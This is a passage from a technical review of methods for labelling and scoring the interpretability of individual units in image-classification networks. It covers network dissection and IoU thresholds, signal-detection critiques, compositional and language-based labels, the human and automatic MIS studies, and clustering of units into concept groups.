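If a unit counts as active on 4% of pixels, even a weak association with brown is enough to pass the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04. Suppose brown covers 10% of pixels and the unit is active on brown pixels twice as often as chance predicts. Its IoU would be 0.8 ÷ (4 + 10 − 0.8) ≈ 0.06. If the unit counted as active on only 0.5% of pixels, the same association would give an IoU of about 0.01.

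Zhou and colleagues chose the tight threshold because it brings out specific concepts. That makes sense if the aim is to find horse units, but the count then describes only the strongest 1 in 200 activations. They say the ranking of networks is stable when the IoU cut-off changes, but they give no counts to support this, and the claim doesn't cover changes to the activation threshold. A loose threshold might well change the ranking, because many units now labelled with different objects would be labelled with a few colours instead.

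### Hits and false alarms

In 2020 Gale and colleagues, most of them psychologists, asked whether units that pass such tests detect objects in the ordinary sense of the word. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then applied several measures of selectivity to the same units. In the last hidden layer, the measures gave very different counts for the 2,239 units they analysed:

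| Requirement | Units that meet it |
|---|---|
| Class selectivity, as Morcos and colleagues defined it, above 0.9 | 1,487 |
| More than 90% of the 60 strongest photographs come from one class | 14 |
| Every photograph of one class activates the unit more than any other photograph | 0 |

Class selectivity gives such high scores because it compares average activations, and most photographs don't activate a typical unit at all. A unit activated by only one photograph gets a perfect score of 1. One real unit scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the photographs that activate it most strongly is the orangutan, which accounts for 14% of them.

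Gale and colleagues prefer measures from signal detection. The hit rate is the share of photographs of an object that activate a unit above a given threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other photographs that do so.

Monarch butterflies appear in 59 of the 60 photographs that most strongly activate unit 1199 in the sixth layer. A threshold that admits only those 60 photographs is therefore almost always right, but it finds only 59 of the collection's 1,241 monarchs, a hit rate of about 5%. Seventy-two monarchs don't activate the unit at all.

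Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but also more of the other photographs. The best compromise is the threshold with the largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate, a quantity called informedness. This unit's informedness is 0.82. With 72 monarchs missed, the hit rate is at most 94%, so the false-alarm rate at that threshold is at most 12%. A 12% rate would let in more than 86,000 of the other 720,000 photographs, compared with fewer than 1,200 butterflies.

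Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the photographs above this threshold do not show the butterflies. Their other figures imply slightly less, at most about 98.7%, which hardly weakens the point. They sometimes call this share a false-alarm rate, but unlike a false-alarm rate, it depends on how rare the butterflies are.

They also tested units that network dissection had labeled "bus": 7 in a VGG-16 trained on scenes, 17 in a GoogLeNet trained on scenes and 25 in a GoogLeNet trained on objects. The test set had 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus classes. The table shows the unit with the highest IoU in each GoogLeNet and one of the two that tie for the highest in VGG-16. The last two columns are calculated from the number of bus photographs among the 100 that activated each unit most strongly, which was 53, 27 and 0.

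| Unit | IoU for "bus" | Hit rate, any activation | False-alarm rate, any activation | Hit rate, top 100 | False-alarm rate, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (scenes), unit 20 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 17.7% | 0.05% |
| GoogLeNet (scenes), unit 824 | 0.17 | 100% | 91.4% | 9.0% | 0.07% |
| GoogLeNet (objects), unit 494 | 0.11 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0% | 0.10% |

None of the 49 units had buses in more than 58 of the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly. The 2014 study's standard for an object detector was 75%, so by that standard the count drops from 49 to zero.

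Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They concede that the dispute is partly about terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is a threshold that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They think unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

The test is somewhat harsh because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a bus behind a traffic light may count as a false alarm. Unit 20 fails as a detector, but its 53 buses are far more than the 0.3 expected in a random set of 100 photographs.

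Gale and colleagues also found a low count, using generated images. They showed people panels of images that strongly activate one AlexNet unit and asked whether they saw a common object, animal or place. At least 80% of viewers said yes for only 4.3% of fifth-layer units, compared with 59.3% of output units. People had given valid object descriptions to 114 of the 256 fifth-layer units (45%) in the 2014 AlexNet, but they were looking at real photographs, and that network was trained on scenes.

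### Why the airplane unit passes

Bau and colleagues found an airplane unit, unit 150, in VGG-16. Its IoU is only 9.0%, but a threshold on its peak activation separates ImageNet photographs with airplanes from those without at 85.6% balanced accuracy.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of other photographs that fall below the cut-off. A balanced accuracy of 85.6% means that the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate is 0.712, smaller than the butterfly unit's 0.82 (a balanced accuracy of 91%). By this measure, the butterfly unit, which Gale and colleagues reject, is better than the unit that Bau and colleagues present as a success. The two groups mostly disagree about what should be called a "detector".

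The rarity of airplanes explains how both descriptions can be true. Suppose that the airplane cut-off has a hit rate of 85.6% and a false-alarm rate of 14.4%:

| Test photographs | Hits | False alarms | Share of photographs above the threshold that show airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 airplanes, 1,000 others | 856 | 144 | 86% |
| 200 airplanes, 99,800 others | 171 | 14,371 | 1.2% |

The second row has roughly ImageNet's proportions, since two of its 1,000 classes are airplanes. The balanced accuracy is the same in both rows.

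IoU is different again because it depends on location. A unit that activates only on tail fins could pick out photographs of airplanes very well and still have a low IoU for airplanes, because it misses most of each airplane. The reverse can also happen. The GoogLeNet unit with an IoU of 0.11 for buses has no bus among the 100 photographs that activate it most. IoU counts all activations above the threshold equally, so it does not reflect whether something else activates the unit more strongly. The two tests also used different images.

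The 1.2% is the relevant figure for someone who wants to tell from one unit's activation whether a photograph shows an airplane. The balanced accuracy is good evidence on whether scene training produced a unit that carries information about airplanes. The number of unique detectors supports only claims that training produced units carrying information about concepts. It is best read as the number of concepts that overlap with some unit's strongest activations clearly more than chance would predict.

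### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A unit may also score poorly because no single word fits it. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) allowed labels to be logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They labeled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 this way, using 1,105 concepts and the usual threshold of the top 0.5% of activations.

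The search starts with the ten single concepts with the highest IoU for the unit. It extends each one with every other concept, using AND, OR or NOT, and keeps the ten best results. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a set length. For unit 106, the best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula covers sports fields in general except football fields.

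| Longest formula allowed | Mean IoU | Units per label | Labels that occur once | Different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 concept | 0.059 | 2.61 | 42% | about 196 |
| 3 concepts | – | 1.03 | 97% | about 497 |
| 10 concepts | 0.099 | 1.00 | 100% | 512 |

The last column gives the number of different labels, calculated by dividing the 512 units by the number of units per label. This number rises to 2.6 times its starting value, although the network is the same, and ends at its maximum, with a different label for each unit.

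Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that units are much more specialised than network dissection suggests. That seems right for unit 106, but 1,105 concepts allow roughly 12 billion formulas of length three, so two units would rarely get identical formulas even if they responded to almost the same things. For example, "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" are different labels. If each distinct formula were counted, the plateau in the widened AlexNets would probably disappear, because 2,048 units could easily have 2,048 different formulas.

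A longer formula can also raise the IoU without describing the unit any better, so the authors checked a random sample of 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. The 88 meaningful units fell into three groups:

- 50 had formulas whose words belong together, such as words for towers.
- 28 had a common visual theme that the vocabulary lacked. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for instance, describes a unit for vertical rails.
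- 10 responded to a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that is not blue.

Some formulas also predict how the network behaves. The unit for non-blue water contributes strongly to the scene class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in such a photograph blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and the same edit also worked on several other networks. Another unit detects ice and igloos as well as clean rooms. Pasting an igloo into a corridor made the network predict "clean room", but this edit did not work on other networks. These examples were hand-picked, but they are better evidence for a formula than a higher IoU is.

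The search keeps only ten candidates at each step, so it can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes a search that always finds it. This could change individual labels, but it can't fix the problem of having so many formulas to choose from.

### Labels for weaker activations

All the labels so far describe only a unit's strongest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for a three-concept formula for each range. They made the search practical by estimating most scores instead of calculating them, which cut the time per unit from about an hour to under two minutes.

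They again used the last layer of a ResNet-18. The mean IoU over all five ranges was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for formulas on the strongest activations and 0.05 for single concepts. This looks like a large improvement until one separates the ranges:

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Share of units with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
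| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The default labels are formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", which cover a large part of almost any photograph. La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of label in every range of untrained networks, so it is no evidence of what a unit has learned. The range with the highest IoU is therefore the least informative, for the same reason that loosening the threshold in AlexNet makes "brown" a more likely label. IoU values are hard to compare between rules that make different amounts of the image active.

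In the stronger ranges, unit 455 responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises, while unit 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. In a sample of 128 units, about 85% had unrelated labels somewhere in their full range, compared with the 31% Mu and Andreas found when they looked only at the strongest activations. Including weaker activations therefore lowers the share of units with a single coherent meaning from about 69% to 15%. These figures depend on people's judgment of which concepts are related, as La Rosa and colleagues point out, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

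### Labels in ordinary language

Other methods, such as the one Dorszewski and colleagues used on transformers, don't need outlined objects. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) averages each unit's activation map into one number per image. It then uses CLIP to find the word that best fits the images with high activations, marking down words that would fit most images anyway.

The CLIP-Dissect paper checks its method on the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, where each unit's correct label is its class name. Broden's concept list includes 267 of the 365 class names. Using the same images and this list, CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name to 58% of those 267 units, and network dissection to 44%. Among 500 randomly chosen units, its descriptions were a good match for 65.5% on average.

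*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase for each unit instead of choosing a word. Its makers collected 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 units and trained a captioning model on them. For a new unit, MILAN uses the active regions in the 15 images that activate the unit most strongly. It picks a phrase that people would be more likely to use for those regions than for other units, which discourages vague descriptions.

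The paper measured how closely each method's labels for networks left out of training agreed in meaning with human descriptions. Higher scores are better:

| Network | Logical formulas | Network dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, objects | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

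The formulas rank last in this comparison, although they have a higher IoU than single concepts. The comparison is partly unfair because a formula doesn't read like a human phrase and network dissection had a larger vocabulary. MILAN has the advantage of training on human descriptions, but it still makes odd mistakes, such as labeling brass instruments as noodle dishes.

Describe-and-Dissect needs no such training. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) use one model to caption the images that activate a unit most strongly, and a language model to summarise the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each candidate, and the method selects a label mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the unit. This helps rule out coincidences. If all the strongest images show sharks in blue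 water, for example, pictures of sharks elsewhere can show whether the unit responds to the sharks or the water. Raters picked the method's label as the best more than twice as often as the next best method's.

These methods label 100% of units almost by definition, because each returns its best answer even for a unit with no clear meaning. Oikarinen and Weng observe that not every unit corresponds to a clear concept. Anyone who wants a count must still choose a cut-off, and the comparison of DINOv2 with other transformers showed that this choice can change which network comes first. With free-text labels, they must also decide when two labels mean the same thing. Counting "dog faces" and "heads of dogs" as two concepts inflates the total, but merging them requires another rule.

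### Tests of the scores

With so many rules in use, researchers have begun to test the scores themselves. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Weng tested 18 scores with two simple checks. One check deletes half of a concept's labels at random, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The other adds as many wrong labels as there were right ones, to imitate a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

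Consider a perfect airplane unit and 100,000 photographs, 200 of them with airplanes:

| Labels | IoU | Balanced accuracy | Share of active photographs with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Half deleted | 0.50 | 99.95% | 50% |
| 200 wrong ones added | 0.50 | 75% | 100% |

Removing half the labels hardly changes balanced accuracy. Unit 150's score of 85.6% is therefore weak evidence that "airplane" is the right label, because a unit that responds to everything that flies could score just as well. The last column resembles the 2014 criterion, which uses only a unit's strongest images. It can't distinguish "dog" from "animal", since every photograph of a dog contains both.

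On real units in image and language models, IoU fell in 94% of cases when labels were deleted and in nearly 100% when labels were added. Only four other scores passed both checks, including the ordinary correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept. Most failures occurred with rare concepts, and most objects in a large image collection are rare. The deduction-based score used by CLIP-Dissect gave mixed results that depended on its settings.

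The paper also used units whose correct concept is known to measure how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation reached 0.88 out of 1 and IoU 0.81. IoU probably did worse because it reduces each activation to "active" or "not active", and no single threshold suits every unit.

These results support using IoU to choose between labels for a unit, but they provide little evidence about the 0.04 cut-off, which determines whether the unit is counted.

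The checks also give reason to doubt tests that rely on generated pictures. These pictures show the concept in the prompt, but nobody has labeled that concept in the other images, so the labels are incomplete from the start. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for free-text labels, compares a unit's activations on generated pictures with those on ordinary photographs. Both of its scores fail the check with deleted labels. *LINE* (2026), a newer labeling method, still uses that benchmark.

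*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that accuracy on output units also can't show whether labels in the preceding layer are right. This matters because concept counts almost always concern hidden layers. The paper instead checks how consistently a unit activates for its proposed label.

The choice of test images changed the labels of many units in the comparison of ADE20K and Pascal. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses this by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test images and labeling the unit each time. It returns a set of possible concepts with a stated probability of including the true one. Applying this to a whole layer could give a range for the number of different concepts instead of a single figure. A difference of a few concepts between two layers might then be smaller than the uncertainty.

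## Interpretability scores for units in hundreds of models

Another approach tests, without using concept labels, whether a person who has seen which images activate a unit can predict how the unit will respond to new ones.

### A prediction test for people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used this test to compare nine networks. One side of the screen showed nine photographs that activate a unit very strongly, and the other side showed nine that activate it very weakly. Two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, appeared between them. Participants had to pick the one that activates the unit more.

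If the strong examples all contain lamps, for instance, the new photograph with a lamp is probably the right choice. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing would score 50% on average. For a convolutional unit, an image's activation is the average over the unit's activation map.

The researchers tested 84 units in each network. They drew a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that wide layers would not dominate the sample. Each unit received 30 answers from different people. The study collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, counting harder versions of the test, and 76,000 of those responses passed the checks for attention and care.

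The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from about 1 million images to 400 million. People answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets raised the score. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison.

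The most direct test of width in this study is the comparison between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50. They have the same number of layers, but the usual version of WideResNet-50 has twice as many units in the middle convolution of each block. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant difference between any of the nine networks, including these two. They considered a difference of 10 percentage points practically relevant and chose the number of units to test so that they could detect a difference of that size. The test could therefore easily miss a gain of two or three points from width.

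The 80% also applies only to images that activate a unit very strongly or very weakly. For ResNet-50 and a CLIP-trained version of it, the researchers kept the examples as extreme as before but repeated the test with new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and the matching low percentiles. Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and some units that people understood well in the easier test were no longer easy to predict.

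### Replacing people with image similarity

The human study cost about $12,000 and covered only a small fraction of each network's units. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automates the test with a program that chooses between the two new photographs. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity trained to match human judgments.

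Call the strong and weak examples E₊ and E₋, and the new photographs q₊ and q₋. The average similarity between a photograph q and a set of examples E is s(q, E). For each new photograph, the program calculates how much closer it is to the strong examples than to the weak ones:

Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

The larger Δ₊ is compared with Δ₋, the easier the choice should be. The paper converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

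p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The machine interpretability score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 such choices for the same unit. Here is one choice for a lamp unit, with invented similarities:

| New photograph | Similarity to strong examples | Similarity to weak examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₊, a bedroom with a lamp | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| q₋, a beach | 0.28 | 0.36 | −0.08 |

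The two differences are 0.28 apart. The paper gives α = 0.16, but multiplying by this number cannot produce the published scores. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ is at most 4 and p would be at most σ(0.16 × 4) ≈ 0.65, but the paper reports units with an average MIS of 0.99. The calculation presumably divides by 0.16 instead, which gives σ(0.28 ÷ 0.16) ≈ 0.85 for the lamp unit.

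The MIS agrees well with human scores, with a correlation of 0.80 across the units from the human study. Thirty answers per unit give only a rough estimate of the true human score, and Zimmermann and colleagues calculate that this noise would limit even a perfect automatic score to a correlation of about 0.82.

The correlation for network averages is 0.98. This comparison has 14 data points rather than nine because it includes two networks in several settings. If those settings are the harder versions of the test, they widen the range of scores, which makes a high correlation more likely.

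A new experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers made their predictions before collecting people's answers. They picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, using only units that nobody had tested. The average MIS was 0.99 for the high groups, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low ones. Answers from 236 people put the groups in the predicted order, with a correlation of 0.85 across units.

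Like the human test, the MIS covers only the extremes of a unit's activation range. All examples and new photographs come from the 200 images that activate the unit most and the 200 that activate it least, out of about 1.2 million. The strongly activating images are the top 1 in 6,000 or so, while network dissection uses the top 1 in 200 positions. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the new photographs from the 2nd and 98th percentiles instead, the scores were much lower.

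### Results for 835 networks

The researchers used the automatic score to test every unit in all but the first and last layers of 835 networks, more than 70 million units in total. All the networks had at least some training on ImageNet's classes. The calculation took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors. The researchers estimate that a human study of the same size would cost over a billion dollars.

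Network averages range from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units score about 0.95 in nearly every network, so most of the variation between averages comes from the lowest-scoring units. Some networks have a separate group of units that score only slightly above 0.5, which means their example images barely help to predict anything.

More accurate networks tend to have lower scores. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average MIS is −0.54 in the paper's chart and −0.5 in its text. However, one version of ResNet-50 is 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet (81.2% against 69.2%) and has nearly the same MIS (0.901 against 0.908). At 88.1% accuracy, the highest MIS in the collection is probably about 0.86.

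A similar pattern appears during training. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet. Its average MIS started above chance, rose to about 0.93 after the first pass and then declined while accuracy kept improving. The early rise came mostly from the later layers. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

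The number of concept detectors seems to change differently from average MIS during training. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, detectors for objects and parts began to appear only after about one pass through the photographs. The networks and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a network can gain concept detectors while its average MIS falls. A unit for the colour blue may be easier to predict than one for airplanes, though each counts as one concept.

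The MIS also varies with a layer's position. It starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily, and drops again in the last tenth. The human study found little relation between position and score, except in its two CLIP networks, but it covered far fewer units per layer.

### How strong is the effect of width?

To study width, Zimmermann and colleagues compared each layer with others of the same type in its network. They sorted the layers into five groups by relative width and averaged the scores in each group. Among convolutional and linear (fully connected) layers, the wider groups had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.94. For batch normalisation layers, the correlation was 0.41, which they call weak. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) had called it moderate in an earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

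These correlations are between group averages. The paper's appendix also gives them for individual layers, where they are much lower:

| Compared with the MIS | Correlation between group averages | Correlation between individual layers |
|---|---|---|
| Width, convolutional and linear layers | 0.94 (5 groups) | 0.26 |
| Width, batch normalisation layers | 0.41 (5 groups) | 0.06 |
| Position, convolutional and linear layers | 0.85 (30 groups) | 0.38 |

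Averaging hides the differences between layers of similar width, so even a weak trend can look almost perfect. A correlation of 0.26 means relative width accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores between layers (0.26² ≈ 0.07). The five averages don't rise in perfect order either, as their rank correlation is 0.70. Judging from the chart, the averages differ by at most about six percentage points.

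In convolutional and linear layers, the best, typical and worst units all tend to score higher in the wider groups, so a few exceptional units do not explain the trend.

Zimmermann and colleagues do not know why batch normalisation layers behave differently. Normalisation itself is an unlikely cause when the layer directly follows a convolution. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies each unit's activations by one fixed number and adds another. The same images stay at the two ends of the unit's range, or the ends swap, so the MIS should not change unless the measurement also includes an activation function. The gap between 0.94 and 0.41 more likely arises because the two groups contain layers from different networks, or from different places within them.

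A larger problem is that wide layers are often late layers, and late layers tend to score higher. The paper mentions depth as a possible confounder, and its figures allow a rough check. If width were related to the MIS only through position, and the relations were linear, the correlation between width and the MIS would equal the correlation between position and the MIS (0.38) times the correlation between width and position. Width and position would need a correlation of about 0.68 to produce the 0.26 found for width and the MIS.

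That value is realistic for convolutional networks. The correlation between width and position is about 0.94 for the 13 convolutional layers of the standard VGG-16 and 0.59 for the convolutions in the blocks of the standard ResNet-50. But many vision transformers repeat the same widths in every block, which lowers the correlation for the whole collection. Position could therefore explain much, but perhaps not all, of the width effect. Comparing wide and narrow layers at the same position would help separate the two.

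Zimmermann and colleagues take their result as a hint that widening layers, rather than adding more, could make a network more interpretable. But relative width is poor evidence for this, because doubling the width of every layer leaves their relative widths unchanged. The AlexNet experiment did change a layer's width directly, and the number of concepts stopped rising noticeably beyond 768 units.

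Theory also gives a reason to doubt that extra units must become interpretable. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study idealised classifiers whose inputs depend on a set of underlying variables. They prove that when there are as many units as variables, each unit matches exactly one variable under certain conditions, including that activations cannot be negative and that the network keeps them small. When there are more units than the task needs, the training loss leaves the extra dimensions unconstrained. Real networks need not meet these conditions, but in this model extra width does not by itself produce more interpretable units.

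### New concepts or repeated ones

The average MIS cannot show whether the extra units in a wide layer add concepts or repeat them, because it scores each unit separately and never compares two units. The next table uses invented layers:

| Layer | Units | Average MIS | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0.90 | 40 |
| Every unit copied | 200 | 0.90 | 40 |
| 100 units added, with 40 new concepts and a score of 0.80 each | 200 | 0.85 | 80 |

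Copying every unit in a layer leaves the average interpretability score unchanged. Adding units for 40 new concepts doubles the number of concepts the layer covers but lowers the average, because the new units are somewhat harder to predict. The average can therefore be higher in wide layers whether the number of concepts grows, stays constant or shrinks.

A unit can also have a high MIS without matching any listed concept, so one layer can have a higher MIS than another but fewer unique detectors.

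### Why larger networks need not score higher

It may seem contradictory that scale does not help while wider layers score higher. But the first result compares networks with one another, and the second compares layers within a network. Consider two invented networks, one twice as wide as the other throughout:

| Layer | Units in the narrow network | Units in the wide network | Average MIS in both |
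|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 64 | 128 | 0.84 |
| Middle | 128 | 256 | 0.86 |
| Late | 256 | 512 | 0.88 |

In both networks, the widest layer has the highest score. But the average over all units is 0.87 in each, so the wider network is no more interpretable. Layers of the same width can also have different scores. The 256-unit layer scores 0.88 in the narrow network and 0.86 in the wide one.

The groups of layers differ by at most six points, which is less than the 10-point difference the human study was designed to detect. Large networks also differ from small ones in more than width. For example, they are often more accurate, and higher accuracy is associated with lower scores.

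In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues had thought that larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more units and so less need for superposition. Their results don't rule out such a benefit, but any benefit was either too small to notice or cancelled out by something else.

### Does the test measure understanding?

A person can choose correctly without understanding what activates a unit. If all the weak examples show corn, the new photograph with corn is probably the wrong answer, whatever the strong examples have in common. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how much this matters. They repeated the human test with two of the nine networks, but replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give little information about what activates it.

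People were now right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, compared with 83% and 80% originally. They would have done no better than guessing if they had relied only on the strong examples. Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses, because ViT-B/32 is further above its own baseline.

The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. With a baseline of 60%, a score can rise by only 40 points. ResNet-50 gains 23 of its 40 possible points, or about 58%, and ViT-B/32 gains 26.4 of 46.4, or about 57%, so the two networks are practically equal by this measure. With either correction, the experiment shows that a raw difference of three points between networks is weak evidence of which one people understand better.

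Colin and colleagues ran this control with people, but the MIS has the same weakness. Part of Δ₊ − Δ₋ is s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋), which depends only on the weak examples. For the lamp unit, this part is 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06. If the strong examples were equally similar to both new photographs, the score would still be σ(0.06 ÷ 0.16) ≈ 0.59. The highest and lowest averages among the 835 networks differ by only about 0.11, so differences in how alike the weak images are could noticeably affect the ranking. Calculating the MIS with uninformative strong examples would measure this effect.

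Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice by asking people to click where a feature would activate in a new image, or to describe the feature in words. The features were learned directions rather than single units. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, four recent general-purpose networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, scored between 71 and 80, while a supervised transformer of similar size scored 86.

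Across their six networks, neither test's results correlated significantly with ImageNet accuracy. This is consistent with the negative correlation of −0.54 across the larger collection of 835 networks, because the correlation for clicking was similar, at −0.48, and six networks are too few to establish it. Five of the six were of similar size, so the study provides little evidence about scale.

Other scores don't use the weak examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how similar a unit's activating images are to one another, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. This removes the shortcut, but the score still needs checking against human judgments. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared this and other automatic scores for learned directions. The scores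 did not correlate with one another or with a score that the researchers had validated in a user study.

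## Grouping units that respond alike

A wide layer can have many detectors but few concepts, because many of its units share a label. Counting shared labels measures this repetition only roughly, because it can treat units that respond to different things as repeats and miss unlabeled units that respond to the same thing.

Clustering compares the units' responses directly. A researcher describes each unit, for instance by the images that activate it most, and chooses a measure of similarity between descriptions. An algorithm then groups similar units, and a person or a language model names each group afterward. The number of groups could replace the number of unique detectors if the groups reliably corresponded to concepts.

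### Dog faces, watermarks and curves

In *NeuroCartography*, Park, Das and colleagues (2021) grouped the units of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) trained on ImageNet. They wanted a map of the network that people could explore, rather than a count.

They described each unit by the 200 images, out of 1.2 million, that activate it most. The similarity of two units is the IoU of their lists, with images in place of pixels. Comparing every pair of units would be slow, so the program gives each unit many short random codes that similar units are likely to share. With the settings that Park and colleagues chose, two units with similarity s match with probability 1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰:

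| Images that two units share, out of 200 | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 22% |
| 36 | 0.10 | 86% |
| 67 | 0.20 | over 99.9% |

Cars and roads often appear in the same photographs, so this first pass may well put a car unit and a road unit in the same group. A second pass separates them by comparing their activation maps on up to 100 of the group's images. On any one image, two units have an even chance of matching when their overlap is about 0.8, but a match on a single image is enough to put them in the same group.

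The method grouped units 460 and 483 of one middle layer, which both respond to dog faces. It put four units of a later layer that respond to watermarks in another group. The first pass grouped units that respond to curves, but the second separated them, because units for different orientations activate at different places in the image. Whether these units represent one concept or several depends on how finely one divides the idea of a curve.

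Park and colleagues tested the groups on 244 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Each task showed image patches for six units. Usually five came from one group and the sixth was an intruder, drawn at random from the rest of the network. Workers marked the units that belonged together, without knowing how many there were. They wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for groups made by hand. For sets of six random units, the error rate was 30.6%.

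Another measure compares the share of workers who included a real member of the group with the share who included an intruder. The real member's share was larger in about 91% of comparisons for automatic groups and 97% for hand-made groups. Workers also described the same group in fairly similar words.

These results are good evidence that the units in a group belong together. But the test doesn't check whether two groups should be merged, so the results are no evidence that the number of groups is right. If the program split ten dog-face units into two groups of five, both groups would pass, and the count would go up by one.

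### Switching off a group

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet one image class at a time. They started from the output unit for a class such as "bee" and picked the 16 units in the layer below that influenced it most. They then repeated this for each of those units, continuing down the network.

Each unit was represented by the 50 image patches that activated it most. These patches came in three sizes and were cut from photographs that the network assigned to the class. One round of clustering sorted each unit's patches by content, for example into petals and leaves. A second round clustered these sets across units. Two units belong to the same group if a set from one falls into the same cluster as a set from the other, so one unit can belong to several groups. GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, then described what the patches in each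 group have in common.

Cao and colleagues checked their choice of influential units by switching those units off. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen units, and at one late layer of GoogLeNet it fell almost to zero. This supports the selection of units but doesn't test the grouping.

Cao and colleagues tested the groups using the "bee" class. In a late layer of ResNet-50, the method had found groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. They took photographs that the network had wrongly classified as "bee" and switched off the petal or background group. The network then no longer classified them as "bee", while switching off random units made almost no difference. The images whose "bee" score fell most also showed the feature that the group was supposed to represent.

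That is stronger evidence than patches that look alike to a person, because it concerns what the units do in the network. But it comes from a few examples, and the groups cover only the influential units for one class. Adding up the groups for all 1,000 classes would count a shared feature, such as a green background, many times, so the method does not give a count for a whole layer.

### Where to stop merging

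The main difficulty is the number of groups. A common procedure, agglomerative clustering, starts with every unit in a group of its own and keeps merging the two closest groups until only one remains. It therefore produces every possible number of groups, and the researcher has to choose where to stop. Suppose a layer has two units for table lamps and one each for ceiling lamps, beds, sofas and trees, with these invented distances:

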